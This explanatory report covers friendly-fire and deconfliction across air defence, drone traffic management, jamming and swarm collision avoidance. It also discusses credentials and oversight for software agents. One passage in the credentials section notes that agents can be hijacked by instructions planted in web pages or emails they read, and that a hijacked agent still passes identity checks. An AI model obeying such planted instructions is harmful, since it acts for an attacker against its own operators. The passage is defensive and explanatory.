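The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. First, Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. Second, air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile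 attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were flying.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error, and no friendly jets flew at that altitude. Patriot worked much lower, in crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Under early tactical guidance, units were not to use the mode, but its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed the Army's attitude.

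*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army also had warnings from operational tests, which had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information was never included in operators' training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the F/A-18 order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them.

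Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. A remedy that only made the batteries slower to fire could have let some of those missiles through.

Under a later Army rule, according to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. In 2003 the software labelled one jet an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile, so a rule for aircraft would not have covered either. The rule protects friendly jets only if the software has since become better at telling them from missiles.

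### Why most alarms can be false

US batteries made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly jets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), which works out to one such loss per 20,500 sorties. The first rate makes the system look far less accurate than the second because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,500 to one.

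If the software wrongly labelled one friendly sortie in 1,000 as hostile and caught every real missile, it would produce 41 false hostile labels and 9 true ones, so 82 per cent of its hostile labels would be wrong. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates, all illustrative except the third, which comes from the actual losses.

| Friendly sorties wrongly labelled hostile | False labels | True labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
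|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 9 | 1% |

To keep wrong labels below 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be lower than about one in 450,000 sorties. Even that understates the difficulty, because a battery looks at the same aircraft repeatedly and several batteries may see it. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each sortie gave 50 separate chances for an error, the tolerable rate per observation would be about one in 22 million. (In practice the chances are not separate, since a broken transponder stays broken however often a battery asks.)

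The same arithmetic shows why silence on IFF is weak evidence of a threat. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer and enemy missiles never answer. There would then be 2,050 silent friendly sorties and 9 silent missiles, so more than 99 per cent of the silent objects would be friendly.

Failure to answer an identification query is more useful as a second test. If a crew fires only at objects that the software labels hostile and that also fail to answer, the 41 false labels in the first row fall to about two, and all nine missiles are still identified as threats. This works only if the software's mislabeling of a friendly aircraft and the aircraft's failure to answer are independent errors. For the Tornado they occurred together, and the battery's poor communications removed another chance to catch the mistake.

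### How sure is sure enough

No percentage is right for every decision, because the consequences differ. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a threat, *F* the cost of acting against a friend, and *T* the cost of leaving a threat alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *T*. So it is better to act only when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *T*).

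If hitting a friend is as bad as failing to stop a threat, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability that the target is a threat. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that acting always stops a real threat, and it leaves out the option of waiting for more information.

In the first row of the table, a hostile label means an 18 per cent chance of a real missile. Firing on that label alone makes sense only if letting a missile through would do more than about 4.6 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly jet. A missile with a chemical warhead heading for a crowded base might well do that much harm, but an anti-radiation missile heading for one radar probably would not, particularly if the crew could take shelter or switch the radar off.

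Commanders can also change how much a wrong decision matters. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, argues for "tactical patience" with uncrewed systems. Losing an uncrewed machine matters less than losing a crew, so the machine can wait or move closer until the identification is clearer. This lowers *T* in the formula, which raises the threshold for shooting.

The threshold also depends on the action. Launching a missile at an unknown object can kill a friendly pilot, while sounding an alarm may wake people unnecessarily. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, people should take cover even when the chance of an attack is only about one in 1,000. Crews therefore need to know how likely a threat is, rather than rely on a single "hostile or not" label, and they need different thresholds for warning, jamming and firing.

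### Tower 22 and the frigate Hessen

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported the first explanation, which came from two anonymous officials. They said the crew at the base had mistaken the attacker for an American drone that was returning at the same time, so nobody tried to shoot it down.

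Later findings changed that account twice. According to The Washington Post, a preliminary assessment in February concluded that the crew had probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was broken 80 per cent of the time. Then The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's full investigation, which found that an unknown object had appeared on the radar about four minutes before the explosion. The crew were following the American drone with their best camera as it landed, and nobody questioned or assessed the unknown object. Soldiers on duty said they had noticed two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter.

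The final report found that the crew left the attacking drone unidentified and did nothing, which in practice treated it as harmless. It does not support the story that they identified the drone as friendly. The base had only electronic jammers and no weapon that could shoot down a drone, because commanders had refused a request for one four months earlier. But the crew could have told everyone to take cover. Investigators found that responsibilities were unclear and that the night crew, led by an enlisted soldier instead of an officer, did not feel able to make important decisions. The base had received a militia's threat to attack about 90 minutes before the strike, and that alone should have made the crew quicker to raise an alarm.

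A month later the German frigate Hessen made the opposite mistake. It had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect ships from Houthi attacks when it fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Both missed, and the Reaper continued its mission. Accounts of the date range from 24 to 27 February. The error involved two allied principals, Germany and the United States, but the same kind of error could happen within one force.

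A German frigate mistakenly fired on a US MQ-9 Reaper drone that was flying with its transponder off. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the frigate asked nearby allies about the drone before firing. A German defence spokesman said those checks "didn't work", according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. The frigate belonged to a European Union mission outside the US-led command and communications structure. The Reaper was on a separate counter-terrorism mission, according to a Der Spiegel report cited in TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*.

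The Hessen's crew received no transponder signal from the drone, and no ally identified it as theirs. Together these would have been fairly strong evidence of a threat if they were independent, but a separate mission could explain both, since a drone on one may be missing from the allies' records and also have a reason to fly with its transponder off. *Hesse" on fire*, an article on the German naval site marineforum, suggests that the American units the frigate asked either lacked a clear picture or were not supposed to know about the flight.

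According to a briefing to the German parliament, quoted by marineforum, the miss was caused by a technical fault in one of the ship's radars. The engineers soon fixed it, and the frigate then shot down two real attack drones within 20 minutes of each other. Waiting for certainty about every silent drone would have put the ship at risk that evening.

### Credentials for software agents

This problem is easier for software agents. A file server can require proof of identity with every request and refuse any request without it. Refusing a friend usually just causes a delay, so the server can be much stricter by default than an air-defence crew. Software often uses the same technique. In one common web log-in method, the server sends a new number and the client returns a value calculated from that number and a shared password, without sending the password itself. *Protocols* also reports that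 the US Defense Department credited staff smartcard log-ins with cutting network intrusions by 46 per cent in a year.

The most basic requirement is that every agent, including every copy of the same agent, has its own credential. Companies are often tempted to give a group of agents a single key because it is quicker to set up, but then the logs can't show which agent deleted a file, and cancelling the key stops the whole group. Volkswagen made a similar mistake on a much larger scale when it used the same master keys across millions of cars, so anyone who extracted a key could attack every car that used it.

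A signed credential is a short statement with a digital signature from an issuer that the receiver trusts. On the invented farm, the scheduling agent's credential might contain four facts: it is copy 2 of the scheduling agent, it works for this farm, it may read and change the flight plan, and its permission ends at 14:00. The farm's identity service signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the service can create one. If a credential works for whoever holds it, a thief can use it, so a careful design also makes the agent answer a fresh challenge using its own private key.

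Delegated authority is harder because an orchestrator often hands work to other agents. It can simply pass on its own credential, but then a sub-agent assigned to read one file can do everything the orchestrator can. It is safer for the identity service to issue a new credential that covers only the sub-agent's part of the job, expires when that part should be finished, and names every party in the delegation chain. If a farmer asks a scheduling agent to plan a flight and that agent passes part of the work to a weather agent, the weather agent's credential should name all three and allow no changes to the plan.

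Current standards for AI agents mostly build on methods that websites already use. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user on another service, has had an extension since 2020 that can record both the user and the program acting for them. In 2025 the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, adopted OAuth for authorisation. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to AI agents. These standards help a service decide who may do what, but not whether two authorised agents should take the same action at the same moment.

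Credentials also have to end. An issuer can revoke a credential by listing it as cancelled, but that protects only services that check the list, and a service with an old copy will keep accepting the credential. Short lifetimes limit the damage, much as Mode 5 shortens the life of a code from a day to seconds. But if every credential lasts five minutes and the identity service is down for ten, every agent in the company becomes unknown. The mass renewals that timed out during the AWS outage were a similar problem. Staggered expiry times and a short grace period for low-risk work make this less likely.

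### When a security agent stops a colleague

The closest software equivalent of a Patriot battery is an agent that looks for intruders and can shut them out. Suppose a company's backup agent starts work at 3 a.m. It reads thousands of files, compresses them and sends them to another machine, which is also what a data thief would do. The security agent cancels the backup agent's credential and stops the process. The company loses that night's backup, and its staff may spend hours investigating an attack that never happened.

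The base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month and intruders take control of five of them. A detector that catches all five but wrongly flags one innocent session in 1,000 will raise about 105 alarms, and 95 per cent of them will be false. These figures are invented, but in any company where intrusions are rare, most alarms from a fairly accurate detector will flag sessions that are still under the company's control.

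The clearest documented cases involve simpler software than AI agents. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program made it treat a core Windows XP file as a virus, and many computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. The AWS health checker made the same kind of mistake, although it was looking for faults rather than intruders.

An alarm in the invented example has about a 5 per cent chance of being real, and the decision rule helps in choosing a response. If leaving an intruder alone does 100 times as much harm as briefly pausing an innocent agent, the threshold for a pause is about 1 per cent, so the security agent should pause the session and ask. If wiping the machine would do ten times as much harm as the intrusion, the threshold for wiping it is about 91 per cent, so the agent should leave that decision to a person with more evidence. Even a pause needs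 care, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable.

The security agent can also use procedural identification. A register of planned work would show that the backup agent is supposed to read those files at 3 a.m. and send them to that machine. As with the Black Hawks' flight times, this works only if the register is up to date and reaches the security agent.

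A valid credential should lower suspicion, but it should not end the check. Intruders steal credentials, and an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. A hijacked agent still has its own credential, so it passes identity tests while working for the attacker.

Confirming an honest agent's identity does not make its action safe. AWS's two Enactors were both legitimate programs doing their assigned job when they erased the database's address. On the farm, the maintenance agent may present a valid credential along with its order to install an update. If the drone is in the air, it should accept the credential but refuse the update.

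## Separating systems in space, time and radio spectrum

A drone that refuses updates in the air has to check every request. The farm could avoid these checks with a timetable, in which the maintenance agent installs updates only between 20:00 and 22:00 and the scheduling agent plans no flights in those hours. Neither agent then has to track what the other is doing. Such a timetable is a form of deconfliction, which means arranging, in advance or during operations, that systems do not need the same place, time, frequency or object. Deconfliction works even between systems that can't identify each other.

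### Boundaries and who may move them

Armed forces have a large vocabulary for this kind of planning. These are the main US measures, most of which allied forces also use.

| Measure | What it does | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Gives friendly aircraft a route on which gunners expect them | The commander in charge of the airspace |
| Coordinating altitude | Keeps helicopters and small drones below a certain height and jets above it | The commander in charge of the airspace |
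| Restricted operations zone | Reserves a block of air for named users for a set period | The commander in charge of the airspace, often at a unit's request |
| Fire support coordination line | Short of the line, anyone who wants to fire must first coordinate with the land commander; beyond it, with any commander whom the fire would affect | The land commander |
| Restrictive fire line | Stops two friendly forces that are moving towards each other from firing across it without the other's agreement | The commander over both forces |

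Each boundary has one owner, because a pilot who moved a corridor without consulting anyone would surprise the gunners beneath it. US forces normally publish the day's boundaries in a single order, and controllers on duty handle urgent changes. Everyone also has to know the exceptions, which the F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 did not know.

The order in which a change takes effect also matters. Suppose the farm moves the boundary between its two drones by 50 metres, giving the spraying drone a strip that belonged to the survey drone. The spraying drone should enter the strip only after the survey drone has confirmed that it has left. If the confirmation gets lost, the strip stays empty, which wastes some space but harms nothing. Sending both drones a changeover time is quicker, but a drone that misses the message will keep using the old map.

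Height bands are probably the simplest safeguard. If two drones fly 20 metres apart in height and each one's height measurement may be off by up to 5 metres, they stay at least 10 metres apart without exchanging messages. Both must measure height from the same reference, however. Otherwise, a drone holding 60 metres above the ground can climb into the path of one holding 80 metres above sea level when it crosses a hill.

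### Drone traffic management

Civil drone operators use a more flexible method, in which each flight reserves its own temporary boundaries. ASTM, an international standards organisation, sets out the rules in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually known as F3548-21 (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). An operator describes a flight as one or more four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and an end time. Two flights conflict if a volume from one shares any point in space with a volume from the other at the same time.

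The operator's software provider then does roughly the following:

1. It uses a shared directory to find out which other providers have flights nearby, and fetches their volumes.
2. It tests the new flight's volumes against them.
3. If it finds a conflict that the regulator does not allow, the lower-priority flight has to give way. Between flights of equal priority, the one planned first keeps its place and the newcomer replans.
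4. It files the plan together with version numbers, which prove that it checked the current plans. If another provider has changed something in the meantime, it has to check again.

Suppose the survey drone holds a block over the east field from 10:00 to 10:04, and the spraying drone's new plan needs part of that block from 10:03 to 10:06. The plans conflict for one minute. The spraying drone could leave two minutes later, fly around the block or fly at another height. F3548-21 leaves that choice to the provider by design.

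The version numbers guard against the kind of out-of-date check that led to the AWS outage. If a provider were delayed as long as the Enactor was, it would have to repeat its check before its plan could take effect.

When a drone leaves its planned volumes, or its position reports stop for too long, the provider marks it as "nonconforming", adds a volume covering where it may go, and warns providers with flights nearby. If the drone does not return to an agreed plan within a time limit, its status becomes "contingent", after which the only option is to end the flight. Regulators can also authorise organisations to publish restricted zones, which providers must pass on to operators.

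ASTM estimates that this kind of planning makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often drones go off plan and how many operators take part. If 90 per cent of drones take part and meet at random, both drones are in the system in only 81 per cent of encounters, so even perfect planning would leave 19 per cent of the collisions, a fivefold improvement. A hundredfold improvement would need about 99.5 per cent participation. That would be hard to achieve across a city, but an owner can require every drone in its own fleet to take part.

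Two delivery companies, Flytrex and Wing, began using the standard in daily commercial operations near Dallas in 2025 (Business Wire, *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*). The companies reported making about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace in January and February 2026, flying at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with no airspace conflicts (Unmanned Airspace, *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service*, 2026). One Wing site is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations (McNabb, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, 2026).

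This is good evidence that competing companies can run the system every day without phoning each other, but weaker evidence that it prevents collisions. The software is designed to stop conflicting plans from being filed, so an absence of conflicts between plans mostly shows that it works as designed. Data on how often drones left their volumes would be more informative. Also, having no events in 8,000 flights rules out only rates above about one in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence.

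F3548-21 has no rules on fairness, so an operator who books early can keep others out. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, a co-chair of the working group behind the standard explains that the group first wanted data from busy drone traffic. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023) lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the topics for the next edition, but the 2021 edition was still current in August 2026. The lack of fairness rules matters less within one fleet, where the owner can rank the flights by importance.

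### Wasted space and sudden changes

Reservations waste space when they are too large or last too long. For example, a drone flying 2 kilometres at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds. If the operator reserves the whole route for the whole flight, each quarter of it is off limits for 200 seconds, although the drone needs only 50 to cross it. Reserving each quarter separately, with a 10-second margin before and after, blocks it for 70 seconds, which is 65 per cent less. But a drone that takes off 15 seconds late will still be in each quarter when its reservation ends.

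Operators can also fit the width of the volumes to what a drone can do. Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes*, predicted where an autonomous drone would probably be at each second and computed the smallest set of volumes that would contain it. Compared with a fixed 300-metre allowance around the route, these volumes took up 17.3 per cent less space and time on a simulated long-distance flight, and 25.1 per cent less on a simulated circuit with stops to hover. On the one leg they tested for robustness, about 0.08 per cent of 10,000 simulated flights strayed outside the volumes. However, the simulated disturbances came from the same model used to size the volumes, so real gusts could well push drones outside more often.

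Sudden changes of plan are harder to handle. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated such a change at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A new restricted zone, such as one police might declare for a VIP visit, forces 40 planned flights to replan. At the same moment, a drone already in the air deviates from its plan. If a new plan isn't approved within 60 seconds, the drone's operator must declare a contingency and may have to end the flight.

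The version numbers now cause their own problems, because whenever one provider files a plan, the other's unfinished checks go out of date and have to start again. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. That would use up nearly half of the airborne drone's minute, without counting the time needed to compute a route and send it to the drone. The directory accepts whichever plan arrives first, so the provider with the slower connection also had to restart its checks more often.

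Jessen's simulated providers only accepted or rejected plans, without negotiating or rerouting, so a system that could do either might cope better. Jessen concludes that the network needs some form of synchronisation or priority for such moments. A single owner can easily add this by letting airborne drones replan first and keeping the rest on the ground until they have finished.

### How much distance a delay costs

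Planning ahead can't deal with a gust, a failed motor or an unregistered drone, so drones also need to keep apart in flight. The communication needed for this is less developed than advance planning. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, a May 2026 paper, says that drone traffic systems do not yet define the radio channel, the message format or how recent a message must be. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that existing technology gives drones no two-way communication with other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed requiring drones flying beyond their operators' sight to detect and avoid other aircraft, but the final rule was still under review in early December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

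The older a message is, the more distance systems need between them. Suppose two drones approach head-on at 20 metres per second each. Both take 0.5 seconds to react and then brake at 5 metres per second squared, and each drone's position may be off by 5 metres.

- **Reaction.** Each drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to brake, so together they use up 20 metres.
- **Braking.** Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, which is 400/10 = 40 metres for each drone and 80 for both.
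- **Position error.** In the worst case, both drones are 5 metres closer than they appear, which adds 10 metres.

They therefore need to start reacting when they appear to be 110 metres apart. For two identical drones with reaction time *t* and position error *e*, the distance is

*d* = 2*vt* + *v*²/*a* + 2*e*.

If the warning arrives two seconds late, the drones, closing at 40 metres per second, need another 80 metres, which raises the total to 190. Slowing down helps more than better brakes, which could not fully make up for the delay because only an instant stop would save all 80 metres of braking distance.

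| Speed of each drone | Distance needed | With a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |
| 20 m/s | 110 m | 190 m |
| 30 m/s | 220 m | 340 m |

These are minimum distances, at which the drones stop just short of touching. A real rule would add the size of the aircraft and an allowance for wind. The formula also assumes that both drones brake. If one has lost its link and flies on, the other has to climb or turn away, because stopping in its path would not prevent a collision. Swarms rely on avoidance rules like this.

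### Jamming one's own drones

Friendly systems also share the radio spectrum. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that drones use for control, video or navigation, and every receiver in range picks it up, friendly or enemy. Identification friend or foe doesn't help, because jamming isn't directed at individual targets.

A jammer is often closer to a drone than the drone's pilot is, so its signal reaches the drone with more strength. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a friendly jammer transmitting at equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's noise is 100 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's commands.

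In Ukraine, both sides lose drones to interference from their own forces. The most specific figure is for Russia. Ukrainian News' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* relays a Forbes report in which the analyst Samuel Bendett said Russia's own electronic warfare disabled about half of its drones. Bendett blamed poor coordination between drone operators and jamming crews. One analyst came across this figure and a Ukrainian outlet repeated it, so it shows at most that the losses were large. An exact count would be hard to make because a pilot who loses the video feed often can't tell whether the cause was a friendly jammer, an enemy jammer or another drone on the same channel.

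There seems to be no comparable percentage for Ukraine. Sandboxx, a military news site, quotes a Ukrainian serviceman as saying that more than 60 drones might be above a single mile of front, and that units have to coordinate their flights to avoid jamming their own side.

Forces can coordinate through a frequency plan, which assigns some bands to friendly drones that friendly jamming crews must then avoid. US forces keep a list of frequencies that their own jammers must not touch. The method is simple but has two limits. Cheap drones on both sides use many of the same commercial bands, so protecting a friendly band also protects the enemy drones in it. Each band also has limited room. If one had room for 10 clear video channels, no plan could let 60 drones within range of each other all use it at once.

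A jammer and friendly drones can also take turns, with the jammer switching off while the drones pass. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cross a jammed area 2 kilometres wide. With 20 seconds added at each end for late launches and inaccurate clocks, the jammer has to stay off for 140 seconds. A gap of that length every ten minutes would leave the area undefended for almost a quarter of the time, and an enemy who noticed the pattern could fly through too. Crews can vary the times, but then they have to send each new schedule to every friendly pilot over radio links that may be jammed.

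Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio.

### The border drone and the Army's laser

In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a small Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Officials confirmed the incident to Altman and Newdick (2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). It is the clearest case that year of one agency's counter-drone weapon hitting another agency's drone, and it counts as same-side harm because both agencies serve the US government.

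Funk and Toropin (2026) date the shootdown to Thursday 26 February, while Altman and Newdick date it to Wednesday the 25th. Wednesday is more likely, because SupplyChainBrain's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas* reports that the FAA learned of the shootdown on the 25th.

CBP had not told the military that it was flying there, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026), and the military had not coordinated its use of the laser with the FAA. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon and CBP both told congressional aides they believed they could fire the laser without the FAA's approval. The agencies had a warning two weeks earlier, when CBP borrowed an Army laser and fired it at a suspected cartel drone that was reportedly a party balloon. The FAA reacted by suddenly closing the airspace over El Paso.

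A restricted zone may even have made the mistake easier. The FAA had already restricted flights around Fort Hancock, and the agencies' joint statement described the target as a "seemingly threatening" drone "within military airspace". Treating everything inside a closed zone as suspect is sound only if every friendly user flying there is on the list, and the Black Hawks in 1994 were not.

After the shootdown, the FAA enlarged the restricted area until 24 June. Air ambulances and rescue flights could still enter by contacting a civilian control centre, which would coordinate with the military task force on the border. This arrangement specifies who may make exceptions and ensures that the weapon's operators are told about them.

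At a classified briefing on 4 March, agency leaders acknowledged serious failures between their organisations, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). The FAA and the military then tested the laser together in New Mexico, and on 10 April the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement, having found that the weapon posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. At Fort Hancock, however, no commercial aircraft were nearby, and the problem was that the crew did not know about CBP's flights. By September the laser was in use again, and military officials said it had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, according to CBS News (2026).

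Organisers of the 2026 World Cup faced a similar mix of agencies. Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (2026) describes several jurisdictions with their own drone detectors, and a company that combined the results into one shared picture. The organisers also approved very few drones. A stadium can do that for an afternoon, but a border agency needs to fly its own drones every day. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, officials put the time from detection to decision at about 90 seconds, which leaves little time to ask other agencies whose drone it is.

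## Keeping a swarm from colliding and crowding

Reserved airspace suits drones whose routes are set in advance. Fifty drones chasing a moving target have no set routes and may fly only a few metres apart, so each one has to avoid its neighbours in flight. Fifty drones make 1,225 pairs, but a drone in a swarm usually tracks only the few others nearby and follows the same simple rule as they do.

### Pushing neighbours apart

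Many of these rules come from a model that Craig Reynolds wrote to animate flocks of birds. In *Biologically Inspired Swarm Dynamic Target Tracking and Obstacle Avoidance*, Page (2024) uses it for simulated military drones. Each drone steers towards its neighbours, matches their direction and keeps a set distance from them. The last rule, separation, prevents collisions.

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, give a formula that covers both attraction and separation. For two drones a distance *r* apart, the force between them is

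*F* = (1/*r*) × (1 − 2/*r*).

A positive force pulls drones together and a negative one pushes them apart. Distances are in arbitrary units, and drones ignore neighbours more than 3 units away. At 2.5 units the pull is a weak 0.08. At 1 unit the push is 1, which equals a drone's full forward thrust, and at half a unit the push is 6.

Simulations can let a drone respond to a push of six times its own thrust. A real drone can't, so a fast one may hit its neighbour before it slows enough. Pushes from several neighbours also add up. Three on the left can push a drone into a fourth on the right, or the forces can cancel out and leave it stuck in mid-air. Page acknowledges this common criticism of repulsion, but argues that drones get stuck only if the model also treats the target as a point that attracts them.

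### Taking half the correction each

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) works with velocities instead of forces. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots get past each other in tight spaces, describe how it developed from an older idea, the velocity obstacle. This is the set of velocities that would make a robot hit a neighbour if the neighbour carried on as it was. For two robots, A and B, ORCA works like this:

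1. A subtracts B's velocity from its own to get their relative velocity.
2. A checks whether this relative velocity would bring them into contact within a chosen time, such as ten seconds.
3. If so, A finds *u*, the smallest change in relative velocity that would avoid contact.
4. A makes half of that change and relies on B to make the other half.

If *a* is A's current velocity and *n* is the direction of the change, A may choose any new velocity *v* for which

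(*v* − *a* − *u*/2) · *n* ≥ 0.

A must change its velocity by at least half the correction in the safe direction, and is otherwise free. On a chart of all possible velocities, the allowed ones lie on one side of a straight line, in a region called a half-plane.

Suppose two robots, each a metre wide, are 10 metres apart and moving towards each other at 1 metre per second each. Their centres travel along parallel lines 0.6 metres apart, but the robots need 1 metre between centres to pass. They will meet in five seconds, so they have to move 0.4 metres further apart sideways in that time, or 0.08 metres per second. Splitting this equally, each robot moves away from the other's path at 0.04 metres per second.

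If two robots on a collision course each made the whole correction needed to avoid the other, they would swerve twice as far as necessary. At the next check, each would find the way clear and turn back towards its original course, putting them back on a collision course. Robots that do this can weave from side to side all the way to the meeting point, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor.

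Each additional neighbour adds another half-plane in which the robot's velocity must lie. The robot picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that lies in all of them, a calculation simple enough to repeat many times a second. In a dense crowd, however, there may be no such velocity, and the robot can only choose the one that comes closest to meeting the constraints.

### A limit on how fast robots may approach

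Control barrier functions take a more general approach, in which a safety filter corrects whatever the robot's main controller was about to do. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a number *h* that measures how safe the current situation is. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter enforces

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

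where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with it. So a robot may approach the limit, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to do so, and at the limit it has to stop approaching.

For two drones, let *h* be the distance between them minus a margin of 2 metres, and let α(*h*), the maximum speed at which they may close in metres per second, be half of *h*. They may then close at up to 5 metres per second when they are 12 metres apart, at up to 1 when they are 4 metres apart, and not at all when they are 2 metres apart. If the main controller wants to close at 3 metres per second when they are 4 metres apart, the filter makes the smallest change to the controller's command that reduces the speed to 1. Some earlier methods in effect did not allow *h* to decrease, which here would stop the drones from getting closer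 even when they were a kilometre apart.

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe and always satisfies this condition stays safe. If noise or an error in the model pushes it past the limit, the same condition brings it back. Designers still need a margin, because if the limit were set at the drone's propellers, the drone could hit something before it recovered. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) similarly concludes that, under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the original safe set.

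### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees are mathematical proofs about idealised robots, so they are only as good as these assumptions.

| | ORCA | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Each robot knows its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes | The controller knows the current situation and how the robot will respond to a command |
| Delay | Robots act on current information | The controller corrects continuously, not at intervals |
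| Braking | A robot can switch to its new velocity at once | The motors are always strong enough to satisfy the condition |
| Neighbours | Each one makes its half of the correction | Their movements are known, or stay within known limits |

Braking is probably the easiest one to overlook. In the example above, the rule lets two drones 12 metres apart close at 5 metres per second. If their combined braking is only 1 metre per second squared, they need 12.5 metres to stop, so they will collide even though they obeyed the rule for as long as they could. A designer can prevent this by also subtracting the braking distance when defining *h*. At that speed, the drones would then have to start braking at 14.5 metres. ORCA has a similar weakness. Chandra and colleagues note that safety is harder to prove for robots that control their acceleration instead of setting their velocity directly, and that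 safety then depends on how often the robots replan.

Old information does harm in the same way, as with the delayed warnings in the previous section.

The assumption about neighbours should be easiest to meet in a fleet with one owner, since every robot can run the same software. But a robot with a failed motor can't make its half of the correction, and during a staggered update part of the fleet may be running a different rule. In the passing example, if B did nothing, A's first correction would leave the robots 0.2 metres too close. A robot that rechecks often will usually correct the shortfall in later steps, but the proof no longer covers this case.

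### Stuck in a doorway

Two robots that stop a metre apart and never move again satisfy every rule described so far. Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that bad things don't happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually happen. Chandra and colleagues report that in practice many robots stay safe by not moving.

A narrow doorway is the standard example of a deadlock, in which each robot waits for the other. Two identical robots arrive at the same moment from equal distances. Each sees a mirror image of what the other sees, and because they follow the same rule, both slow down and then stop. ORCA on its own often stalls here, even though it handles open spaces well.

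To avoid a deadlock, the robots have to behave differently from each other. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) does this by changing only their speed. Before each movement, a robot checks how symmetrical the encounter is, and if a deadlock looks likely, one robot speeds up or slows down. In the most symmetrical case, its speed has to change by at least a factor of two for the robots to get through without touching.

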